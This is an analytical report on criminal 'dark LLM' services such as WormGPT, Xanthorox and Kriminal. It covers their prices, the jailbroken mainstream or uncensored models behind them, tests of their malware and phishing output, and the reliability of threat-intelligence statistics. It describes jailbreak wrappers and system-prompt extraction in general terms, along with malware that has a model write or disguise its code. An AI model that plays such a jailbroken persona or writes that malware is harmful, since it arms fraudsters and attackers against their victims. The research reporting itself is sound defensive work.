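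Several new names appeared in the summer of 2026. MessiahGPT was on sale by July, and *Weaponized AI* (2026), a report on underground forums by the security company Trellix, describes its advertisement on BreachForums. Anyone could ask it 50 questions without registering, and paid plans started at $8 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. The operator claimed to have trained a model from scratch with no concept of harm or illegality, and published a table in which MessiahGPT answered every category of request that ChatGPT and other chatbots refused. Trellix could not verify the technical claims.

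MessiahGPT's operator changed tone, as Last had. The forum advertisement offered ransomware, phishing kits and help with planning physical attacks. eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* reports that the public website markets coding, research from public sources, and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. The evidence of criminal customers is stronger for MessiahGPT than for most of these products. According to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud reported in August 2026 that hackers had used it.

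Luciferus followed within weeks. On 24 August, the security company Sophos noticed an advertisement for it on Exploit, one of the more serious criminal forums. The seller, Optimus_Prime, had joined in April and published 21 posts. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the seller pitched Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller also claimed that it had its own model, but Sophos could not confirm this or any of the other claims about performance and privacy. The forum post listed tiers named Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the website listed Junior, Middle and Pro at $22, $34.75 and $47.14.

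Other sellers that summer aimed at different customers. Kriminal.ai resold access to xAI's Grok through a site that anyone could find on Google, with five price tiers and a cryptocurrency checkout styled like that of the payment company Stripe, according to Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. A Russian-speaking seller called Trim built a commercial attack platform on jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026). The seller of APEX-AI, which cost $100 a month, made unusually modest claims, telling forum members that it was a tool and not a wizard, and that anyone hoping for a finished virus from one prompt should probably look elsewhere.

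The table lists the main products in the order they appeared. The prices are what sellers asked, and nobody has shown how many customers paid them.

| Product | First offered | Where | Asking price | Last known state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | June 2023 | Hack Forums, then Telegram | €60–100 a month; €550 a year; €5,000 private copy | Maker closed it on 8 August 2023 | Simonovich |
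| FraudGPT | July 2023 | Telegram, criminal markets | $90–200 a month; $800–1,700 a year | First Telegram offers gone by August 2023; name still in use in 2026 | SiliconANGLE, Rapid7 |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | BreachForums | $10 | Probably a ChatGPT wrapper | Sancho and Ciancaglini |
| KawaiiGPT | July 2025 | GitHub | Free | Available in November 2025 | Unit 42 |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Telegram, forums, own website | $50 a month; $220 for life | On sale in November 2025 | Unit 42 |
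| DIG AI | September 2025 | Tor | Free | Running in December 2025 | Help Net Security |
| MessiahGPT | July 2026 | BreachForums, own website | From $8 a month | Running in August 2026 | Trellix |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | Exploit, own website | $22–75 a month | On sale in September 2026 | Markovic |

The lowest price for a dark LLM has fallen sharply since 2023, although some services, such as Xanthorox and APEX-AI, still cost $100 a month or more. Competition probably explains part of the fall. Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen accounts on legitimate AI services are often the default at the low end of the market. Trellix found a dealer on Exploit who bought stolen Claude logins in bulk, paying between 50 cents and $35 depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance remained. A criminal with one of these logins can try to jailbreak a leading model instead of buying access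 to a dark LLM.

### Buyers, victims and the law

People who buy from an anonymous criminal have nobody to complain to if the product is bad or doesn't exist, but some do receive a product. SOCRadar's researchers paid in cryptocurrency for access through one of the sites that use the WormGPT name. A bot handled the first part of the sale, a person with poor English sent the payment code, and a Telegram chatbot was working within about an hour. The researchers found the chatbot mediocre, but it answered requests for malware.

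On 10 February 2026 a BreachForums user posted what he said was the full user database of wormgpt.ai, with email addresses, payment data and subscription records for more than 19,000 people. Both the description and the number come from him. If the data are genuine, police and blackmailers can now try to identify the people behind the email addresses.

A database of 19,000 users would not establish how many buyers or criminals there were, because it can include people who registered and never paid, as well as journalists and security researchers. Most of the other numbers in circulation have similar problems. One of the WormGPT copies that Cato examined had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, and WormGPT 4's had 571, but joining a channel is free. KawaiiGPT's creator reported over 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week, while its Telegram channel had 180 members.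 Red Hot Cyber's *DIG AI* (2025) repeats its operator's claim of about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours, which doesn't show how many people used it. Last's figure of 200 paying customers is the most believable of the sellers' claims because it is modest and roughly matches the revenue. It also suggests that a product could become notorious worldwide with only a few hundred buyers.

Less is known about who the buyers are. Rapid7 believes that the WormGPT name attracts both beginners and experienced attackers. Sellers advertise on forums ranging from Hack Forums to the more demanding Exploit, which supports this view. DIG AI's banners targeted people already shopping for drugs or stolen cards. Some potential customers may be leaving the market. The threat intelligence company Flashpoint reports that more offenders now run automated tools on their own machines, although those who still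 want a ready-made service mostly find it on Telegram.

There is little public information about prosecutions. Krebs on Security identified WormGPT's maker, Last, without reporting any charges against him, and SOCRadar's history, written almost three years later, ends its account of him with the closure of the service. Rapid7 attributes the closure to attention from law enforcement and the media but names no investigation. Simonovich infers only that the people behind WormGPT feared legal trouble. None of this rules out a case against Last or another operator. Sellers have not always hidden well. Netenrich traced CanadianKingpin12 to an email address through his forum registration. DIG AI's operator, Pitch, may be harder to find because the service's servers are on Tor. Resecurity worked with law enforcement on DIG AI, but the evidence it helped preserve concerned people who had used the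 service to make sexual abuse images of children.

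## What runs behind these services, and how good is their output?

Sellers of dark LLMs advertise their prices and make claims about their products, but they seldom name the underlying model, so investigators have to obtain the product and test it to find out. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), from Indiana University Bloomington, was the first study to do this systematically. "Malla" is the researchers' shorthand for a malicious LLM application. Their data come from 2023, so their quality scores describe models far weaker than today's, but later investigators have found much the same setup behind newer products.

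### Buying the products

Lin and colleagues searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and collected 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 advertised an LLM for crime, and these offered 14 services in total.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by paying. With others, they had the same trouble as Cisco Talos had with FraudGPT. They paid on the websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, which promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but they received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to sell. They therefore never tested WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two most famous. The WormGPT shop was advertising a "v4", so it may well have belonged to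 an imitator rather than Last.

They also studied 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can make a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. They used software that flags text as "not safe for work" to find suspicious descriptions, then asked each chatbot for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. A chatbot counted if it gave at least one usable reply in three tries, so a hobbyist's all-purpose jailbreak could pass as easily as a criminal's tool. The 198 chatbots are good evidence of what a public jailbreak could produce in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how many people wanted one for crime.

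### Identifying the model

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, so the researchers could read which model each program called. XXXGPT had a demonstration on Poe, which displays the model behind each chatbot. BadGPT, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT ran on websites, where the researchers recorded the traffic between the site and their browser. EscapeGPT's traffic contained the name of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. It also contained a setting for a jailbreak.

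For DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, these clues fell short of proof because the sellers' own servers sat between the customer and the model. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, repeatedly and at different settings, and collected 15,114 replies. The classifier learned from these replies to tell the six models apart by their text and code. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples left out of its training, it was right about 87 per cent of the time when it named a model (precision of 0.87), and it recognised about 87 per cent of each model's replies (recall of 0.87).

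The classifier attributed DarkGPT to OpenAI's Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5, and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download. The classifier could only choose among six models, so it would have misidentified any service that ran on a different one. But each attribution agreed with a separate clue. For instance, DarkGPT's chat page named Davinci-003, and FreedomGPT's software contained a link to the Luna model.

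None of the nine sellers had built a model. Six of the services ran on OpenAI's models and one on an uncensored model. The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, consisted of jailbreak prompts and sold for ten Hack Forums tokens each. The free chatbots were even more uniform, with 174 using GPT-3.5, six using GPT-4, 16 using versions of Anthropic's Claude and two using an uncensored open-weight model called Pygmalion-13B.

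The study's summary table gives a different impression. It lists five services as "uncensored LLM", including WolfGPT, which Lin and colleagues trace in the text to Davinci-002, a commercial model on OpenAI's own servers. They call a model uncensored if it will generate anything without filtering, and they judged that two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, did so. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed their customers' requests to these models without a jailbreak. But nobody outside OpenAI could download or alter the models, so they have little in common with the ones Hartford releases. The label on EscapeGPT looks like a mistake, since Lin and colleagues write that it used a jailbreak on GPT-3.5, which they class as censored. Of the five, only FreedomGPT ran on an uncensored model that people could download to their own computers.

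This matters because a company can switch off a model it hosts. OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March only four of the nine services were still available.

### Where the jailbreaks came from

Lin and colleagues collected 182 jailbreak prompts from the services and free chatbots. Fifty-two of these were hidden, and the researchers recovered them just by asking the chatbots to repeat their instructions. EscapeGPT's prompt resembled one on Jailbreak Chat, Alex Albert's website for hobbyists.

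The researchers then checked whether a customer could have done as well with free jailbreaks. They found 96 public jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5, used them to request malicious code, and compared the results with the services' code. They measured Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two samples share divided by the number of distinct elements across both, so a perfect match scores 1. EscapeGPT's code scored 0.26 on average against code from public jailbreaks and 0.19 against code from other services. In the closest case, a service's code and a public jailbreak's code differed only in the programmer's comments.

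The comparison does not show that sellers copied hobbyists' prompts. Several of the services ran on GPT-3.5, so their code may resemble the public jailbreaks' code because the same model wrote both. The comparison also used 3,908 samples from public jailbreaks and only 146 from the services, which made a close match with a public jailbreak more likely by chance. Still, customers could have got very similar code for free.

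### Testing the output

The researchers took their test requests from the sellers' advertisements, which often included screenshots of the product at work. Of the 31 requests, 21 were for code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The researchers sent each request to every service three times.

They scored the replies in stages. A reply first had to contain some code, an email or a web page, which ruled out refusals. Code then had to compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program, and a web page had to work in a browser. Emails had to score 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula on which 12 is roughly the level of someone finishing secondary school. The remaining code and websites went through VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus products, and the remaining emails went through a spam filter called OOPSpam.

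The table gives the results from Lin and colleagues as shares of all replies.

| Service | Asking price | What ran behind it | Code that compiled | Emails that passed every check | Websites that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% | 20% |
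| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | 0% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | 0% | 27% |

More expensive services did not produce better results. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, beat BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, on all three tasks. The email and website scores are rough because each is based on only 15 replies (five requests, each made three times), so a single reply moves a score by nearly seven points. WolfGPT did best on emails largely because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words that the spam filter counts.

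EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet their scores for code ranged from 5 to 67 per cent. Much of the gap arose because the model supplied code for 78 per cent of the requests through EscapeGPT but only 14 per cent through XXXGPT. Refusals probably explain much of that difference. On the free chatbots, about half of the replies to requests for phishing websites were refusals on ethical grounds, though each chatbot had produced something malicious at least once. In 2023, OpenAI's refusal training was apparently still blocking requests from people who had paid for a product without refusals, which counts against Pliny's claim that guardrails are theatre.

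FreedomGPT's uncensored model, by contrast, supplied code for 90 per cent of the requests, but little of the code compiled, and none of its phishing websites worked.

VirusTotal flagged none of EscapeGPT's working code and only one sample of DarkGPT's. That is limited evidence of quality, because antivirus products partly rely on matching files to known malware, and this code was new. Two security professionals examined 30 code samples and 30 websites that had passed every check, and judged all but four of the programs and three of the websites malicious. The malicious code included programs that delete files or steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

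Some advertisements went beyond generic malware and showed requests for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of one particular security hole. Lin and colleagues tested the services on two known holes in VICIdial, a call-centre program. The services wrote 50 exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five of the 22 attempted the right kind of attack, and many of the others just printed a description of the hole or downloaded a web page about it. The researchers also tried 39 exploits, including these 22, on WebGoat, training software with deliberately simple flaws. Seven succeeded, which suggests that the services could reproduce a textbook attack but not adapt one to a real target.

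### Did the phishing fool anyone?

Whether people believe a phishing message is a better test of its quality than whether it passes a spam filter. Lin and colleagues recruited 83 adults in the United States online, showed each of them nine emails and nine websites, and asked whether each one was phishing. Some of these came from the criminal services, some were phishing from before GPT-3.5, and some were genuine.

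The participants caught 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails and 69 per cent of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. The services' phishing was therefore less convincing than the phishing criminals had produced without them. The participants were also very suspicious because they had just been asked to look for fraud. They mistook 37 per cent of the genuine emails and 45 per cent of the genuine websites for phishing.

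The services' emails were recognisable as fraud more by their approach than by their English. About 77 per cent pressed the reader to verify an account, reset a password or send money urgently, compared with 30 per cent of the older emails, which more often invited a reply or pointed to an attached invoice or job offer. The difference may partly reflect the prompts, which the researchers took from the sellers, and a skilled fraudster might ask for something subtler. The test also left out sender and web addresses, which the services do not supply and which often expose a fraud in practice.

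Lin and colleagues looked for their samples in real attacks and found none, but their search was very unlikely to find any. For code, they checked whether anyone had already reported an exact copy to VirusTotal, and an LLM rarely writes the same program twice. For phishing, they had 36,343 web pages for comparison but only 71 real emails.

### What WormGPT earned

Customers paid for these products anyway. Lin and colleagues found a Bitcoin address and an Ethereum address that WormGPT used, and added up the income from the currencies' public transaction records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the two addresses received $28,325, of which $26,783 came from 27 Bitcoin payments and $1,542 from 57 Ethereum payments.

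A public ledger is far better evidence than a seller's claims, but these payments don't fit well with the other information about WormGPT. Last closed the service on 8 August, but customers were apparently still paying five weeks later, perhaps to someone else using the name. Lin and colleagues checked that the amounts were in line with WormGPT's prices, yet the Ethereum payments average $27, less than half the price of the cheapest monthly subscription. The 84 payments are also well short of the 200 customers Last claimed, unless many of them paid by other means.

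The original WormGPT may also have differed from the nine services in the study. According to Unit 42, it reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and its maker, Last, said he had trained it further on malware and other criminal material. The people who later took over the name used mainstream models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one of the two WormGPT copies Cato Networks examined appeared to be a wrapper around xAI's Grok. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that the other probably used Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

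### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's creator began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The creator claimed to have built its models and to run them on private servers, without relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and said the service was for ethical hacking and research. Access cost $300 a month, and a package with extra training and round-the-clock support cost $2,500 a year.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo describe Trend Micro's tests of the service. When asked, Xanthorox wrote a program that loads and runs a hidden payload, and another that disguises JavaScript code. Both were well written, with clear comments and instructions, and an attacker could have used them unchanged. But Xanthorox had no internet access, so it couldn't research a target or read criminal forums, and it had no information about fairly recent security holes. The researchers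 did not test phishing because, under Xanthorox's terms, anyone who tried it risked having their account closed.

The researchers asked Xanthorox for its system prompt and readily got it. Much of the prompt was a jailbreak, and the rest mostly gave the chatbot a flirtatious female character. The jailbreak was suspicious, because someone with full control of a model can train away its refusals and has no obvious need to jailbreak it. When the researchers asked what Xanthorox was based on, the answer was repeatedly Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's own computers.

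What a chatbot says about itself is poor evidence because models often get such questions wrong. Sancho and colleagues therefore sent their findings to Google, which investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox was using its models in breach of its rules. Google could see how its customers used its models, so its confirmation is about as reliable as outside evidence can be, but it doesn't show whether Xanthorox also used other companies' models.

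Renting from Google may also explain why Xanthorox was so limited. Browsing criminal websites or cloning bank pages would attract Google's attention, so the operator had reason to restrict what customers could do, even though they were paying for an unrestricted service.

### The market at the end of 2025 and in 2026

Ciancaglini and Sancho reviewed the wider market at the end of 2025 and found no home-built models running on criminals' own equipment. Most sellers offered "jailbreak-as-a-service", because building a competitive model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise, while a jailbreak lets the seller benefit from the billions of dollars that legitimate companies have already spent. Uncensored models are free to download, but Ciancaglini and Sancho judged none as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox.

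The Kriminal service followed the same pattern in 2026. Its operators told a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of somebody else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the security company found Kriminal's suppliers listed in the website's code, next to links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. The code identified xAI as the main supplier, and when the researchers told the chatbot to drop its character, it said it was Grok 4. The code listed versions of Grok 3 instead, but those are also xAI models. It also listed Claude, but Todd points out that nothing else confirmed this, and the code does not show how Kriminal got access to it. Kriminal's homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user.

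ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* extends the finding to other criminal storefronts, including DadGPT and one using the WormGPT name. These storefronts relied on models or hosting from legitimate companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

*ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026"), a report by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, describes data that leaked from a WormGPT service in February. The service ran on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with instructions saying it had no limits. It also looked up summaries of news about cyberattacks and used them in its answers. The network scanning tools it advertised did not exist. Only 200 of the service's more than 4,000 accounts had a subscription. Mistral released the model in September 2023, after Last had closed the original WormGPT, so the leak must have come from one of the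 services that reused the name.

In December 2026 Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg published a wider study. They found sellers asking $60 to $700 for ordinary models passed off as specialised hacking AI, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (roughly, "Hackers got conned too"). The study's main example is a service whose source code had leaked. It ran on a Mistral model and had over 4,000 registered users, about 200 of them paying. It advertised a generator of viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but no such generator existed. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) adds that the service only retold public material. The details match the February leak so closely that this is almost certainly the same service, not a second case.

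### What the sellers depend on

Most of the services that researchers have managed to examine resell jailbroken access to a mainstream model, and a few resell access to an uncensored one. The trade therefore depends, in different ways, on both jailbreaking and uncensoring models, the practices that people such as Pliny and Hartford defend.

A wrapper around Grok or Gemini needs a working jailbreak, and a new one whenever the developer blocks the old one. Public collections make jailbreaks easier to get, and EscapeGPT's prompt suggests that at least one seller used these collections. But there is little evidence that sellers in general rely on hobbyists. The instructions behind Xanthorox and Kriminal mostly told the model to ignore its rules, which a seller could write without help. The evidence connects these sellers more firmly to jailbreaking as a technique than to anything Pliny has published.

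The connection is more direct for uncensored models. FreedomGPT packaged a model file that someone else had altered and put online for anyone to use, and it would have had nothing to sell without a file of that kind. Hartford's ownership argument does not cover uploading such a file.

WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and the leaked WormGPT service could have gone on sale even if every hobbyist had stopped publishing jailbreaks and uncensored models in 2023. The first two relied on older OpenAI models that rarely refused requests, and the third gave an ordinary open-weight model some instructions.

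The two kinds of service also differ in who can stop them. Google and xAI can close a reseller's account, but a seller or customer who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account. ThreatDown says this is why a criminal might prefer a free uncensored model, even a weaker one, to a subscription such as GhostGPT, which costs about $50 a week and sends every request through a company that can record it.

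## How reliable is threat-intelligence reporting on criminal AI?

Buying and testing a dark LLM shows what it can produce, but not how many offenders use it or whom they harm. Most evidence on those questions comes from threat intelligence, meaning reports by security companies, AI developers and public agencies on attackers and their tools. Each of these organizations sees only part of what criminals do and has something to gain from how it presents its findings.

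### Who can see what

Security companies have the widest view because they read criminal forums and Telegram channels, collect malware samples and investigate break-ins at their customers. Customer incidents are the best of this evidence because they show that an attack took place, but the figures can still be misread. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from the security company Group-IB with the same title as the Trellix report, describes 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's identity checks with deepfake photos. Group-IB identified 88 devices in that case, so there were probably far fewer offenders than attempts.

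Forum posts are much weaker evidence because anyone can write one. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines posts gathered by the threat intelligence company Flare, and warns that an unknown number come from undercover analysts, who have to keep contributing to remain convincing. Offenders who have found a method that works also have good reason to keep it to themselves. News coverage can also prompt posts that analysts using a keyword search would count as mentions of a criminal AI tool. In January 2025, for example, a user of the forum XSS wrote that GhostGPT was all over the news, but that they couldn't find the original and wondered whether it existed.

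Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, so they gain when readers are worried. Dupont and colleagues call this marketing through fear, uncertainty and doubt. Exaggerated claims also come from universities. A 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware used AI, but experienced security professionals quickly debunked that figure.

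Many security companies are more careful than this. Rapid7 describes the criminal AI market as volatile and very prone to hype. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* concludes that most offenders are not trying to build their own AI hacking platforms. These findings deserve extra weight because more frightening ones would have been easier to sell.

Only AI developers can see what offenders typed and what the model replied, but they see it only for accounts on their own platforms. That leaves out open-weight models that offenders run themselves. With a wrapper such as Xanthorox, the developer sees the reseller's account and not the reseller's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. Developers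 also have mixed incentives when they report misuse. Misuse is embarrassing, but catching it makes a company look vigilant, and a report that hackers achieved a great deal with a model advertises how capable the model is.

Police and other public agencies learn about crimes mainly from victims and seized computers, so they are the most likely to know about actual losses. But many victims never report a fraud, and those who do can rarely tell whether an LLM wrote the message that fooled them. Agencies may gain budgets and powers from a serious threat, and they often withhold details to protect an investigation. They also aren't fully independent of security companies. For example, Group-IB helped Spain's Guardia Civil dismantle a phishing business in October 2025. Such cooperation is useful, but a police warning that relies on a company's findings should not count as a second source for those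 findings.

### Halcyon's 3,810 per cent

In June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who leads ransomware research at the security company Halcyon, told a trade conference that posts mentioning AI-powered tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, an increase of more than 3,810 per cent (Muncaster 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Her team had examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five underground markets.

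The arithmetic is correct, since the rise of 1,448 posts is about 38 times the original 38. But a percentage this large depends heavily on the small starting number. If Halcyon had found 76 posts in December and the same number in February as it did, the increase would have been about 1,855 per cent. Two months are also too few to distinguish a trend from a quiet December or an unusual February.

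Across all 102 sources, 1,486 posts is an average of about 15 each for the month, or one every other day. Repeats could explain a large part of that. A hypothetical bot that posted one seller's advert once a day in 53 channels would have produced 1,484 posts in February. Kaiser described sellers who work in a similar way, using bots to automate their sales on Telegram and offering the same service through several channels so that it survives if one closes.

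An advert also isn't evidence that anybody used the product. Most of the offers were for stolen or jailbroken accounts on ordinary AI services, starting at ten cents for a ChatGPT login. Some buyers may just want a cheap subscription, and some sellers never deliver, so nobody can work out the number of victims from a count of these posts.

Counts of attempted attacks can mislead if they don't separate criminal activity from tests. According to Halcyon's *ROC STAR REPORT* (2026), more than 99.9 per cent of the attempts to encrypt its customers' files in February 2026 were tests that the customers had arranged. This doesn't mean that criminals left them alone, because Halcyon reports stopping nearly all threats before that stage. Halcyon also estimates that it saved its customers at least $67.5 million, which represents about 15 incidents at its assumed average cost of $4.5 million each.

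Other companies' counts are very different. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts about criminal AI toolkits in the first six months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). That is roughly 2,500 times Halcyon's February rate. The two companies must be counting different things in different places, and Flashpoint describes "high-density spamming" in the channels where these tools are sold. Halcyon's figures are reasonable evidence that sellers advertised AI tools more in February than in December in the places it watched, but they can't be used to estimate how much crime followed.

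### Group-IB's 23,621 posts

Group-IB counted forum posts over seven years, so its figures don't depend on a single month with few posts. It searched thread titles for terms such as "AI", "LLM" and "GPT", and counted first posts and replies separately.

| Year | First posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,017 | 24,872 |
| 2020 | 6,021 | 29,190 |
| 2021 | 3,757 | 23,390 |
| 2022 | 4,592 | 43,516 |
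| 2023 | 24,084 | 315,650 |
| 2024 | 26,134 | 279,105 |
| 2025 | 23,621 | 298,231 |

Group-IB announced a 371 per cent surge in first posts since 2019. The figure is correct, but the whole rise had happened by 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. First posts then plateaued, and the 2025 total was 2 per cent below that of 2023 and almost 10 per cent below that of 2024. Group-IB acknowledges in its white paper that interest peaked in 2023.

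The press release also gave the increase in replies as 1,199 per cent. Replies in 2025 were about 12 times the 2019 figure, an increase of 1,099 per cent, so the company had evidently given the new total as a percentage of the old one. Greenberg repeated the error in *AI Is Driving Another Wave of Cyber-crime*. The error makes little practical difference, but it shows that at least one journalist repeated the number without checking it against the data.

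The bigger problem is that the search matches words in thread titles, so it would count a thread asking whether AI will take programmers' jobs or one warning that FraudGPT is a scam. "GPT" is also the name of a common way of partitioning hard disks. Group-IB found 5,017 matching threads in 2019, years before anyone sold a dark LLM. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* described the messages as discussions of AI-powered tools for criminal purposes.

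Checking search results can sharply reduce the number that count as relevant. Dupont and colleagues searched Flare's collection for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 and got 12,707 threads. After checking summaries of them all, they kept 163, or about 1.3 per cent. They excluded some real abuse because it was outside their subject, including threads about making sexual images of people without their consent, so their result doesn't mean that only 1.3 per cent of Group-IB's posts are relevant. But the true share could be much smaller than readers would assume from the headline.

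Group-IB also claimed that AI abuse "dominated" dark web discussions in 2025, but nobody can judge this without knowing the total number of posts. Flare was collecting about 150,000 forum and marketplace posts a day in November 2025. Group-IB counted 321,852 AI-related posts and replies in the whole of 2025, slightly more than two days of Flare's collection. The companies monitor different sites, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI was a minor topic. Sophos provided a better comparison in 2023, when it found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two forums and almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. A researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* suggested measuring the share of criminal products that sellers advertise as AI-powered, but cautioned that "advertising does not mean adoption".

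Post counts can also understate criminal use. Once a tool is ordinary, people use it without starting threads about it, and Flashpoint believes that much criminal AI has moved out of public view. The plateau in posts since 2023 therefore isn't evidence that criminal use has levelled off.

Caveats often disappear as such figures spread. Group-IB wrote that at least three dark LLM sellers "likely" had more than 1,000 customers in total. Greenberg wrote that the sellers had more than 1,000 users, omitting "likely".

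### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

Counting posts is difficult partly because so few can be tied to an attack. Analysts can take a malware sample apart and see what it does, which makes it seem like firmer evidence, but they still may not know who made it or why.

Researchers at New York University built a prototype called Ransomware 3.0 to test whether an LLM could run a ransomware attack. The program contained written instructions instead of finished malicious code. When it ran, it sent the instructions to an LLM, which wrote the code. During their final tests, the researchers uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, to see whether antivirus products would detect it. None of the major ones did. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had not clearly marked the file as academic work.

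On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). In the same press release, ESET said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that something can be done, but added that the threat was "very real". In its research post, ESET said that nobody had seen the program in an actual attack and that its function for destroying files seemed unfinished. The company knew nothing about the program's origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

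The day after ESET's announcement, ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, described the malware as the first ransomware to use AI in its attack process. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that the mistake was discovered two days after the announcement. On 3 September, ESET updated its post to mention the academic study but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

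ESET's mistake was smaller than iTnews suggests. iTnews reports that the company took the files for working ransomware by malicious actors, but ESET had described the code correctly and called the program a likely proof of concept from the start. However, its headline announced a discovery of ransomware, which most readers would take to mean that criminals had made it. ESET's claim to be first was also soon challenged. In September, researchers found MalTerminal, a program that requested ransomware code from OpenAI's models. Ciancaglini and Sancho conclude that MalTerminal must be the older program, because it relied on an OpenAI service that the company had withdrawn in November 2023.

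The university also benefited from the confusion. Md Raz, the study's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that uploading the file had been "a stroke of luck", and that the program was covered so widely because it had been presented as being "in the wild", meaning in real use. Academics, too, have an incentive to publicise threats, even when they have no product to sell.

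### LameHug and malware with known targets

LameHug is better evidence of criminal or hostile use because it reached real targets. In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported that state agencies had received it. Once on a computer, the malware requested code from an AI model on Hugging Face to search the machine for information and send that information out. The Ukrainian team attributed LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group with suspected links to the Russian army.

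The two programs worked in similar ways, but PromptLock was evidence only that the technique was possible. LameHug had been sent to recipients, a national agency had investigated the attack, and there was a suspect. The evidence is still limited. The attribution was made with "moderate" confidence, so it could be wrong, and the use of AI doesn't show that LameHug stole more than ordinary spyware would have. LameHug also targeted government agencies, so it is evidence about espionage more than about WormGPT's customers.

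Other samples fall between these two cases. In November 2025, Google reported on PROMPTFLUX, malware that queried Gemini for new ways to disguise its own code. Google considered it early-stage, and its author had switched off some features. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that many criminals will adopt malware of this kind. If it relies on an AI company's model, the company can disable it by cancelling its API key. If it runs its own model, it has to download 10 gigabytes or more, which is hard to hide.

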